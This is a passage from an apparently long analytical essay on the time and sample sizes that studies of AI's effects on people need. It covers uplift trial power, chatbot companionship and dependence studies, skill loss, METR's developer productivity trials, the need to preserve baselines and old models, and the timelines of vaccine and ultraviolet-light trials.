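The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the terms in square brackets are 0.0475 and 0.09, which sum to 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives roughly 430 people per group.

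| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

Halving the improvement from 5 points to 2.5 more than triples the number of people needed to detect it. A doubling of the success rate is also much easier to detect in a task that a quarter of novices can already do than in one that only a twentieth can. This is why Active Site could see differences more clearly in single tasks and steps than in the full sequence, even though the full sequence was the better measure of the danger.

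Stricter standards of proof require larger groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting a false-alarm risk of only 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the required group size from 430 people to about 730.

The same guidelines warn of contamination, where people in the comparison group use AI anyway. If three in ten did so and benefited as much as the AI group, the comparison group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6.5%, and the study would need about 970 people per group at the usual 5% significance level. Active Site mostly avoided this by blocking AI tools on its devices and network. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use.

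With enough money, a trial could include the extra participants without taking much longer, because laboratories can work in parallel. A trial with two groups of 430 would be nearly six times the size of Active Site's. Six laboratories could finish the sessions in eight weeks, compared with 48 weeks for one laboratory running six batches in turn. At Active Site's cost per participant, the trial would cost nearly $11M, or somewhat less because the laboratories could share one design.

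Extra money helps less when suitable people are scarce. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and experts differ more from each other. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a comparable task without it. Comparing each expert's two results removes much of the variation between people, so the study needs fewer participants. But each expert has to do two tasks in sequence, which lengthens the exposure stage.

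Some researchers think uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on an attempt to develop a test protocol with volunteers. It argues that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than a test of whether uplift occurred, because regulators and designers don't yet face a simple yes-or-no decision.

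Later work on the Active Site data gives this view some support. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice and that many participants whom the trial had counted as planning one step correctly had carried out a faulty plan. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. The reanalysis needed no new participants, but it appeared more than fourteen months after the sessions ended. AI could do much of that kind of reading soon after a trial ends.

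Descriptive work can explain a result and suggest what to test next, but a company or government still needs a large comparison to find out whether AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%.

### Effects that take time to appear

Adding participants makes a study's estimate more precise, but the study can still only measure effects that appear before it ends. A one-month study of a million people would measure the one-month effect almost exactly, but it would miss an effect that takes two years to appear.

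More people can make up for less time if the risk is the same every month. A study of 1,200 people for one month and a study of 100 people for a year both cover 1,200 person-months. If an accident is equally likely in any month, researchers should expect the same number in each study. This doesn't work for anything that builds up over time, such as a habit, an attachment or the loss of an unused skill, because the shorter study observes nobody after the first month.

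*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that show the difference. In one, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later for the final questions. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, from distant to strongly relationship-seeking.

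After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had used the distant ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points. After a single conversation, the versions made no detectable difference to either outcome. The second experiment was already large, and adding participants would have made its estimate of the effect of one conversation more precise without showing the effect of twenty conversations.

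Kirk and colleagues drew participants for both experiments from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one experiment or the other. Comparisons between the two groups are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons between versions within an experiment. In one comparison between the groups, the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI at the end were twice as high after a month as after one conversation.

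Four weeks was also too short to show how some of the changes would continue. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was about 4 points. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed a little over two weeks after the experiment ended. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A longer experiment could show whether the sadness was building steadily or was a reaction to the ending.

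The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and distant versions was zero, with a range of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. This is strong evidence that a month of short conversations made little difference to emotional health, but we can infer very little from it about people who talk to a companion every evening for three years.

### Dependence on chatbots

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

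People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Average use was only about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours over the month.

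Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly during the trial, but holidays or the season could account for either change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, researchers might have taken any lasting habit as a sign that companions are unusually addictive.

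Two longitudinal studies published in late 2026 measured the same people repeatedly over about a year. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) returned to the participants of a five-week experiment from the summer of 2024. In that experiment, 89 people used an assigned AI system for at least 10 minutes a day to talk about matters such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 carried on as normal. Neither group became measurably more dependent over the five weeks.

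A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. Those who had been more motivated to use AI at the end of the experiment, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use, meaning use they found hard to control and that interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for much more of this link than how often people used it. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, including loneliness and mental health, only age was reliably linked to problematic use.

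These results identify possible warning signs, but they can't show how much problematic use grew, because Suh and colleagues first measured it at the one-year survey. They also can't show that motivation caused problematic use, since some people may have been prone to both. With only 114 people, the study could easily have missed weaker links.

The follow-up survey took the typical participant 19 minutes, and paying all 114 people $20 each came to less than $2,300. A study like this needs little money and few hours of labour, so AI would make it only slightly cheaper and would not remove the year of waiting. The follow-up was possible because participants in the original experiment had agreed to be contacted again. Asking for that permission in every short trial would take almost no effort and would allow later follow-ups.

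*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group of existing users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. The survey covered 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Time spent with other people accounted for much of this link, since heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who did so reported lower wellbeing.

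The associations were small, and the order of events is uncertain because the study measured time with others only at the second survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. A third survey would help show which change came first, but researchers would have to wait again.

The study also lost 63% of its participants. Almost 60% of the original group had stopped using the recruitment platform, so the researchers had no way to reach them. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences statistically, but no adjustment can fully recover the outcomes of the people who left. At the same rate of loss, a study that needs 430 people per group after a year has to enrol about 1,160.

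Participants were followed for 12 months, but data collection took 20 months, from the first enrollment in September 2024 to the last follow-up surveys in May 2026. Recruitment ran for about a year, and enrolling everyone in one month would have saved most of the extra time. AI could help with that by finding and screening volunteers, but the 12 months between surveys would remain.

The randomised trials described here lasted three to five weeks, while the evidence covering a year comes from people who chose how to use AI. A year-long randomised trial would be hard to run because, although researchers can block chatbots in a laboratory for four hours a day, they can't easily keep a comparison group away from them at home and at work. They could instead assign people to different versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did. That would show whether the design of a companion matters over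 the long term, but not whether having one is better than having none.

### Loss of skill

AI can help someone do a task today and leave them worse at doing it alone later. This effect is easy to study when it appears immediately. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, participants who then worked without it did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never had it.

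Learning a new skill shows a similar pattern. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI averaged about 50%, against 67% for those who had not. According to the review, a drop in performance right after help ends may partly reflect lower motivation or the sudden change in conditions. Some benefits of AI may also last, since customer-support workers kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down.

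Most of the studies in that review cover minutes to weeks. To find out whether a loss lasts, researchers would have to test the developers again after six months and compare those who kept using AI with those who stopped. Testing 5,000 developers instead of 52 on the first day would measure the immediate loss more precisely but would not show whether it lasts.

The best-known evidence from longer use concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found at least one growth of a certain type in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this evidence. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The number of growths found per procedure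 did not fall significantly, though a drop would be expected if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial also found that the same kind of AI didn't improve detection.

Adding more procedures of the same kind would not answer these objections, because they concern the comparison. Researchers would do better to randomly assign some doctors to receive AI later than others and test both groups without it at regular intervals. Such a study would have to last as long as skill takes to fade, and each year fewer doctors would remain without AI as hospitals adopt it.

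Interviews and observation can show how skills change without measuring how much. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a year-long study of radiation oncologists, the doctors who plan and deliver radiotherapy, at a hospital that used AI to help plan treatments. Suh and colleagues summarise its lesson as a warning that early gains in performance can hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Such studies are slow because researchers have to be there while the change happens. Designers of a later trial can use the findings to choose which skills to test.

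### Children and adolescents

Studies of children face the longest waits, because some of the most important outcomes appear only in adulthood. Short experiments can still settle some questions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students' learning largely avoided this harm. A school choosing between two AI tutors could use such a result within a term.

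The effects of growing up with human-like AI are much less clear. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of evidence on young people's wellbeing, calls the research uneven. Chatbots appear to relieve depression and distress in some settings, but the studies were short, and results for adults may not apply to teenagers. The review fills some of the gaps with the judgement of experts and young people. Their judgement is quicker to gather than years of measurements, but it can't confirm what happens to a child over time.

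*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young chatbot users and record their use, symptoms, any suicidal thoughts and whether they seek treatment. It recommends measuring these often enough to catch short-term changes in each person. AI could make frequent measurement much cheaper, for example by analysing thousands of brief daily reports. Within a few months, such detail might reveal a link between bad weeks and heavy chatbot use.

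Researchers who want to know how children fare at a later age must wait for them to reach it, however often they take measurements. A study that enrols 11-year-olds in January 2027 to find out how they are doing at 16 can't produce its main result before 2032, and a two-year delay in enrolment would push that to 2034.

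## Evidence that can only be collected now

Some studies need an early start even though they are short. Suppose researchers want to know how well junior programmers find errors in code without AI. The test takes only an afternoon, so its length is rarely a reason to start early. But by 2029, most junior programmers may have learned the job with AI, and researchers would then have few others to compare them with. The planner therefore also needs to know the last date on which each step of a project can still be done.

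People who have never used AI are already a minority in some groups. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025, 68% of the less educated participants and 77% of the more educated had used AI before. Researchers who need 430 people who have never used AI have to screen about 1,720 if one person in four qualifies, and 21,500 if one in fifty does. In the second case, the people they find will probably be unusual in other ways, such as their age or their distrust of technology.

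Researchers can instead ask AI users to work without it for a while. This is easy when the task is short, as in the Argentine experiment, which took people 21 minutes on average. But someone who has relied on AI for years may have lost skills or never gained them, so a test without AI may show them working worse than they would have if they had never had it. People must also agree to work without AI, and some programmers now refuse.

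### METR's developer trials

METR encountered these refusals while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In both, open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long the task took.

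METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. They expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Pay per hour | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
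| Early 2025 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, AI slowed the original group down in early 2025 and sped up the returning members by the end of the year, though both later intervals include no effect. METR judged the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping, because more developers than before declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

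Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. If developers keep the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. Recruiting ten times as many developers who do the same would only make the 5% estimate more precise. For this reason, METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably too low, though it can't tell by how much.

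If developers hold back a task before METR assigns it to be done with or without AI, the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair. Abandoning a task after assignment is more damaging, because the tasks finished with AI and those finished without it may no longer be alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the long ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was.

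Even the recorded times became harder to interpret. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken. Some also wrote code of different quality, or different amounts of tests and documentation, depending on whether they could use AI.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals, although METR attributes most of them to developers' higher expectations of AI. Raising the rate again would help but be expensive. At $50 an hour, the developer's 20-hour task costs $1,000 without AI and $100 with it. At $150 an hour, it costs $3,000 and $300. As AI improves, a larger share of the budget goes to paying people to work without it.

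### METR's later measurements

METR's February 2026 post lists several ways to redesign the research. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed task so that developers can't choose which tasks to hold back. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. The other options are questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone.

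METR had already tried using records of ordinary work. In January 2026, seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts while working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. On these tasks, AI appeared to make people 1.5 to 13 times faster. Epoch AI, which has used a similar method, warns that such figures are an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so they would not have spent all the estimated hours.

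In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Looking back, they put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Nobody can check that recollection against what the same people would have answered at the time. The developers in METR's first trial, which was running in March 2025, expected to be faster with AI but were slower. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so both could be right, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about recollections.

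METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports the newest result. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

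Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse. But this design measures only how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6, not how much either model helps compared with no AI, which the earlier trials were meant to measure.

### Studying a technology that keeps changing

AI becomes harder to study as it spreads, for several reasons, including the loss of the comparison group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Most worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company.

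Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. A study has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. It has internal validity if only AI access caused the difference between the groups. It has external validity to the extent that the result holds for other people, places and times.

**Models that change mid-study** can damage construct and internal validity. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted. The developer had updated it, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If an update reaches some participants before others, the groups differ in more than the treatment, which weakens internal validity. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be fair, but the result describes a changing mix of systems instead of one model.

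The risk grows with the length of the study. A model can also become unavailable. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that a US export-control directive made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The strongest model still available scored 10.8 points lower on a demanding coding benchmark. A three-month study of Fable 5 that began in May would have had no access to the model for almost three weeks.

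**Contaminated comparison groups** threaten internal validity. One interviewee expected more cheating in AI studies than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably can't get the drug. The Argentine researchers told participants not to leave the experiment's web page and showed a warning if they did. Still, 31% of the comparison group left it during the task, compared with 19% of the group with AI. Participants had a reason to look for help, because better answers earned more money, but leaving the page doesn't prove that they consulted a chatbot. People can also pass on what they have learned from AI to colleagues or classmates in the comparison group. Withholding AI from the comparison group for longer makes a study more realistic but gives this more time to happen.

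Users' skill with AI varies between people and grows with practice. If one study group happens to contain more skilled users, this threatens internal validity, but researchers can reduce the risk by measuring skill beforehand and balancing the groups. Improvement with practice also threatens external validity, which is harder to address. A novice who gets little help from a model today might succeed with the same model after six months of practice, so a study of today's novices can understate what people will later do with it.

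**Shifting baselines** also threaten external validity. Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" to mean the reference point against which people judge a result, such as what someone can do with an internet search. As ordinary search engines and office software gain AI features, comparisons with the old tools apply to fewer real situations. But updating the baseline with each new model can hide a large total change. If each of five new models makes people 1.3 times as productive as the one before, each gain looks modest, but together they make people 3.7 times as productive.

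The nine problems that Paskov and colleagues list do not include people refusing to work without AI. They did their interviews in July and August 2025, as METR's second trial was starting. Within six months, refusal had become METR's main reason for changing its design. Planners should therefore allow for comparisons becoming impractical sooner than the people running them expect.

### Baselines of skill, belief and institutional performance

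Tests of what people can do without AI are among the most useful baselines. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) explains that AI companies' own records cover millions of conversations but can't replace these tests, because they show only what people produce with AI's help. Measuring how a person's unaided ability changes requires testing it at the start and again later, and no later measurement can supply a missing first result. Fan recommends testing whether people retain a skill and can apply it to new problems and, with their consent, linking the results to records of how they used AI.

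Employers can take such measurements during ordinary work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests setting aside some tasks for people to do without AI and repeating the measurement over time. A hospital, for example, could do this with a set of stored scans. Employers would be wise to keep some of the test material unpublished, so that staff in later years haven't already seen the answers.

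Fan also cites a case in which the baseline already existed. An online learning platform had recorded how students studied before ChatGPT came out, so researchers could compare this with later behavior across 3.2 million interactions. After the release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could answer. Their scores on supervised retention tests fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. Other things may have changed in the same years, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but researchers couldn't have seen the decline without the earlier records.

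Researchers need to record beliefs while people hold them, because people who have changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. Useful questions include how much people trust AI advice on health or voting, whether they think AI systems are conscious, and how well they expect to do a task with and without AI. Asking the last question made METR's first trial much more informative, because METR could compare what developers expected with what happened. A survey can easily keep the same wording for years.

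Institutions create some baselines unintentionally. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It could make this comparison because software teams keep a dated history of their code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Testing that assumption requires the old code as well as the counts.

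Courts, regulators and safety teams could keep similar records of how long their decisions take, how often they reverse them and how many errors audits find. They should keep several measures, since any single one may mislead. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. A sample of complete case files, stored with proper protection for the people in them, would let later researchers apply measures not yet thought of. The records have to be collected now, but analysing them is compressible labour and can wait for better AI.

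This evidence will be much more useful if researchers can find the same people again. At enrolment, researchers can ask participants for permission to contact them later, link their results to other records and reuse their data for new questions. They should also ask for contact details that work outside the recruitment platform, since Zhang and colleagues lost most of their participants when people left the platform used for their study.

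### Preserving old models

Researchers also need the models themselves. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label every version clearly and give researchers secure access to older ones. Changes to the hidden instructions, safety filters or connected tools can also alter the results, so these need to be preserved too. A developer can preserve all of this without releasing it to the public. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, researchers can keep their own copy.

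The table shows which measurements depend on acting early.

| | People in 2026 | People in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | possible only now | possible only if someone keeps the model |
| 2029 model | never possible | can wait |

Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a 2026 model today, and 45% can do it with the newest model in 2029. The 25-point rise could come from better models or from people getting better at using them. If researchers still have the 2026 model, they can give it to novices in 2029. If 30% succeed, changes in the people and their other tools account for 10 points of the rise, and the newer model accounts for the other 15.

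A regulator deciding whether to restrict new models would want to know that split. If nearly all of the rise came from practice, holding back the next model would do little, and the models already in circulation would be more dangerous than the original tests suggested.

### Baselines for obsolete models

Measurements of a particular model can lose their value quickly. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown it measured then no longer described current tools. A company deciding in 2029 whether to release a new model will learn little from how much a 2026 model helped novices. Someone could reasonably argue that researchers would do more good by saving the money to study the new model.

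This argument is strong against large trials meant only to measure today's model, but much weaker against baseline measurements of people and institutions. A test of how well nurses judge symptoms without AI remains useful after a developer retires a chatbot, and researchers will need it for comparison if they want to know in 2030 whether nurses have lost that skill.

An old measurement of how much a model speeds people up can still be useful, because it can be combined with later comparisons between models. METR found that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Suppose an earlier study had found that people did the same task 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI. Multiplying the two would give an estimated speedup of 2.7 times for Fable 5 over no AI, without anyone having to work without AI again. The estimate would be reliable only if the two groups of participants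 were similar, and errors would build up as more comparisons were combined. But if nobody measures a model against no AI while people are still willing to work without it, later comparisons between models can't replace that measurement.

Old trials can also show how far to trust cheaper methods such as surveys. METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in its 2026 survey, and METR suspects this was because they knew people had misjudged AI's effect on their productivity before. The size of the slowdown measured in METR's 2025 trial is out of date, but the gap between developers' expectations and the result is still a reason to treat self-reports with care.

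Whether to collect a baseline with no immediate use depends on its cost and the chance that someone will need it. A skills test that adds $20,000 to the cost of an existing study and has a 5% chance of informing a later decision is worth running if its results would be worth more than $400,000 to that decision. At the same 5% chance, the results of a new trial costing $1.9M, as Active Site's did, would need to be worth more than $38M.

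## Trials limited by biology, hardware and field conditions

Vaccines, air-cleaning lamps and security chips all need physical tests, and each test lasts at least as long as the process it measures. The standard sterility test for an injectable drug keeps samples in culture for 14 days because slow-growing microbes need that long to show up. In a trial that counts heart attacks, researchers have to wait for participants to have them. An influenza trial that opens in Canada in May will record few infections before winter. A factory takes months to make a new chip for testing. Finding out whether a filter survives two years in a dusty workshop takes two years, unless engineers can wear it out faster in a laboratory.

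### How long it takes to count enough events

Many medical trials are event-driven, which means that they end once a set number of participants have had the event of interest, such as an infection or a death. If a trial needs E events, has N participants, and a fraction r of them have the event each year, then

years to an answer ≈ E / (N × r)

Suppose a trial needs 150 infections, and 1% of its 30,000 participants are infected each year. That is 300 infections a year, so the trial would take six months. With 60,000 participants, it would take three months.

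The number of events needed depends on how well the treatment works. Let R be the event rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so that R is 0.5 for a treatment that halves the rate. For two equal groups, 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm,

events needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln R)²

| Reduction in the event rate | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1,920 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 50% | 65 |

Opening more sites shortens the time needed to record enough events, as long as events are as common at the new sites as at the old ones. It doesn't shorten the delay before an event can count. A vaccine needs time to produce immunity, and a cancer caused by radiation may take a decade to appear. If this delay is 6 weeks and recording enough events takes another 24, a trial lasts 30 weeks. Ten times as many participants would reduce it to 8.4 weeks, but adding more could never bring it below 6.

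New sites also help little where the disease has died down. For a seasonal disease, sites in the other hemisphere help more than extra sites nearby, because a trial running in both Canada and Australia passes through two winters in a year.

### Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine

Design can take up a small part of a vaccine programme's time, as the fastest programmes in history show. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the drug company Moderna and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for a vaccine. Moderna says it completed the first batch for human use on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, after testing. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the US regulator then accepted the application to test it in people. Moderna's slide presentation *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time*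 (May 2020) dates the first injection to 16 March, 63 days after the vaccine sequence was chosen.

Phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, began on 27 July. Moderna announced its first result on 16 November.

| Period in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | 2 | designing the vaccine |
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | making the first batch |
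| 7 to 24 February | 17 | testing the batch |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | delivery, clearance and preparing the first trial |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | early human trials and animal studies |
| 27 July to 16 November | 112 | phase 3, up to the first result |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 310 days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have shortened the total by less than 1%. The design was quick because scientists had already spent years learning how to make mRNA vaccines and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. AI could shorten such preparatory research considerably, but someone would still have to do it before the outbreak.

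**Waiting for biology** took up much of the 133 days before phase 3. Moderna (2020) listed the data it needed before the large trial could start, including safety and immune responses from people who had received both doses in the first trial, and a safety report from the second. It also needed animal studies showing that the vaccine produced antibodies, protected animals deliberately exposed to the virus, and did not make a later infection worse, as some experimental vaccines for other viruses had done. Volunteers received their doses 28 days apart, an interval that faster analysis would not have shortened, and their immune systems then needed time to respond.

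**Waiting for infections** came next. Phase 3 enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Cases counted only from 14 days after the second dose, so even the first person to join could not contribute one before 7 September. The plan called for 151 cases and assumed that 0.75% of the placebo group would fall ill within six months, or about 112 of 15,000 people. If the vaccine prevented 60% of cases, the vaccine group would have about 45, for a total of 157. Moderna could therefore expect to reach 151 cases after a little under six months of counting.

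The virus spread faster than that in the autumn of 2020, and the vaccine worked better. By the announcement on 16 November there were 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, for an estimated efficacy of 94.5%. The worsening epidemic roughly doubled the count to 196 within two weeks, and the estimate was then 94.1%. In a country with a tenth as many infections, the same trial would have needed ten times as many people to finish in the same time.

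**Waiting for production** held up the programme at the start, when Moderna spent 25 days making a batch and 17 testing it. The public would need far more doses than the trials did. On 1 May, before phase 2 had begun, Moderna announced a deal with the manufacturer Lonza to make up to a billion doses a year, so much of the work of expanding production overlapped with the trials. That figure was based on a dose of 50 micrograms. Phase 3 used 100, which would halve the number of doses from the same quantity of vaccine. Factory planning therefore depended on the dose, which the trials had not yet settled when the companies signed the contract.

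### AI and the length of drug trials

Amodei thinks even this was too slow, and that regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. The first injection came just over two months after the design. By late September, two months after phase 3 began, the earliest participants had been eligible to count as cases for less than three weeks. Approval that early would have required a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels or deliberate infection of volunteers.

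Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the number of deaths a cancer trial must record supports this. To detect the effect of a drug that lowers the death rate by 20%, a trial must record about 630 deaths, compared with about 65 for a drug that halves it. If AI designs much better drugs, trials could be smaller and shorter. Amodei also expects AI to produce cell and animal models that predict human responses more accurately, which would reduce the number of attempts needed. He says drugs against ageing need such models most, because ageing takes decades.

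In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Patel had pointed out that most trials fail because the drug does not work. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress today.

Patel's point concerns how often drugs fail rather than how long trials take. If fewer drugs failed, companies would get more approved drugs from the same number of trials, but researchers testing a successful drug would still have to recruit patients and wait for enough events. That wait is shorter only if the drug has a larger effect, the event is more common or the trial is larger.

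There are few published measurements of how much AI has shortened trials, and Amodei's figure of one year is a guess about future drugs. For a decision in the next few years, recent trials of similar treatments are a safer source for F in the deferral test.

### Ultraviolet light and respirators

Vaccines arrive months into a pandemic, so people who work on pandemic preparedness are also interested in physical defences that would work against a new virus from the first day. One is germicidal ultraviolet light, which inactivates viruses and bacteria in the air. Conventional lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers shield them inside appliances or aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates living tissue, so its lamps might be able to shine directly into occupied rooms.

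Researchers can measure within hours how fast a lamp inactivates a virus in a laboratory chamber. Finding out whether lamps reduce infections among people in real buildings takes much longer, because those people also meet in corridors, buses and homes without lamps.

*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, a trial led by Kenneth Rockwood, compared far-UVC lamps with placebo lights in 550 people. It started in October 2021 and was once expected to finish in April 2023, but finished in May 2025. AI can shorten the analysis, but not the 43 months of the trial. The trial's size also limits the effects it can detect. If the participants had 300 infections, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in infections of about 28%, and would probably miss one of 12%.

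Australian researchers reported about 12% fewer respiratory infections in a trial of conventional ultraviolet appliances in aged-care homes. Flinders University's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections* (2025) presents the technology as a possible way to protect residents against seasonal and new viruses. In InSight+ (2026), the researchers describe the benefit as significant despite funding constraints. The trade magazine CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness* (2025) describes what appears to be the same trial and calls its success limited. An effect this small is easy to confuse with chance, so readers can reasonably disagree about it.

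Some of the trial's problems came from working in real buildings. HelloCare (2026) reports that pandemic restrictions stopped the team from sampling air and surfaces, and that laboratories did not always confirm what had caused an illness. The researchers also warned that results may depend on the appliance, its position and the layout of the home. AI might quickly model the airflow in many layouts, but someone would still need to check the predictions in a few real homes.

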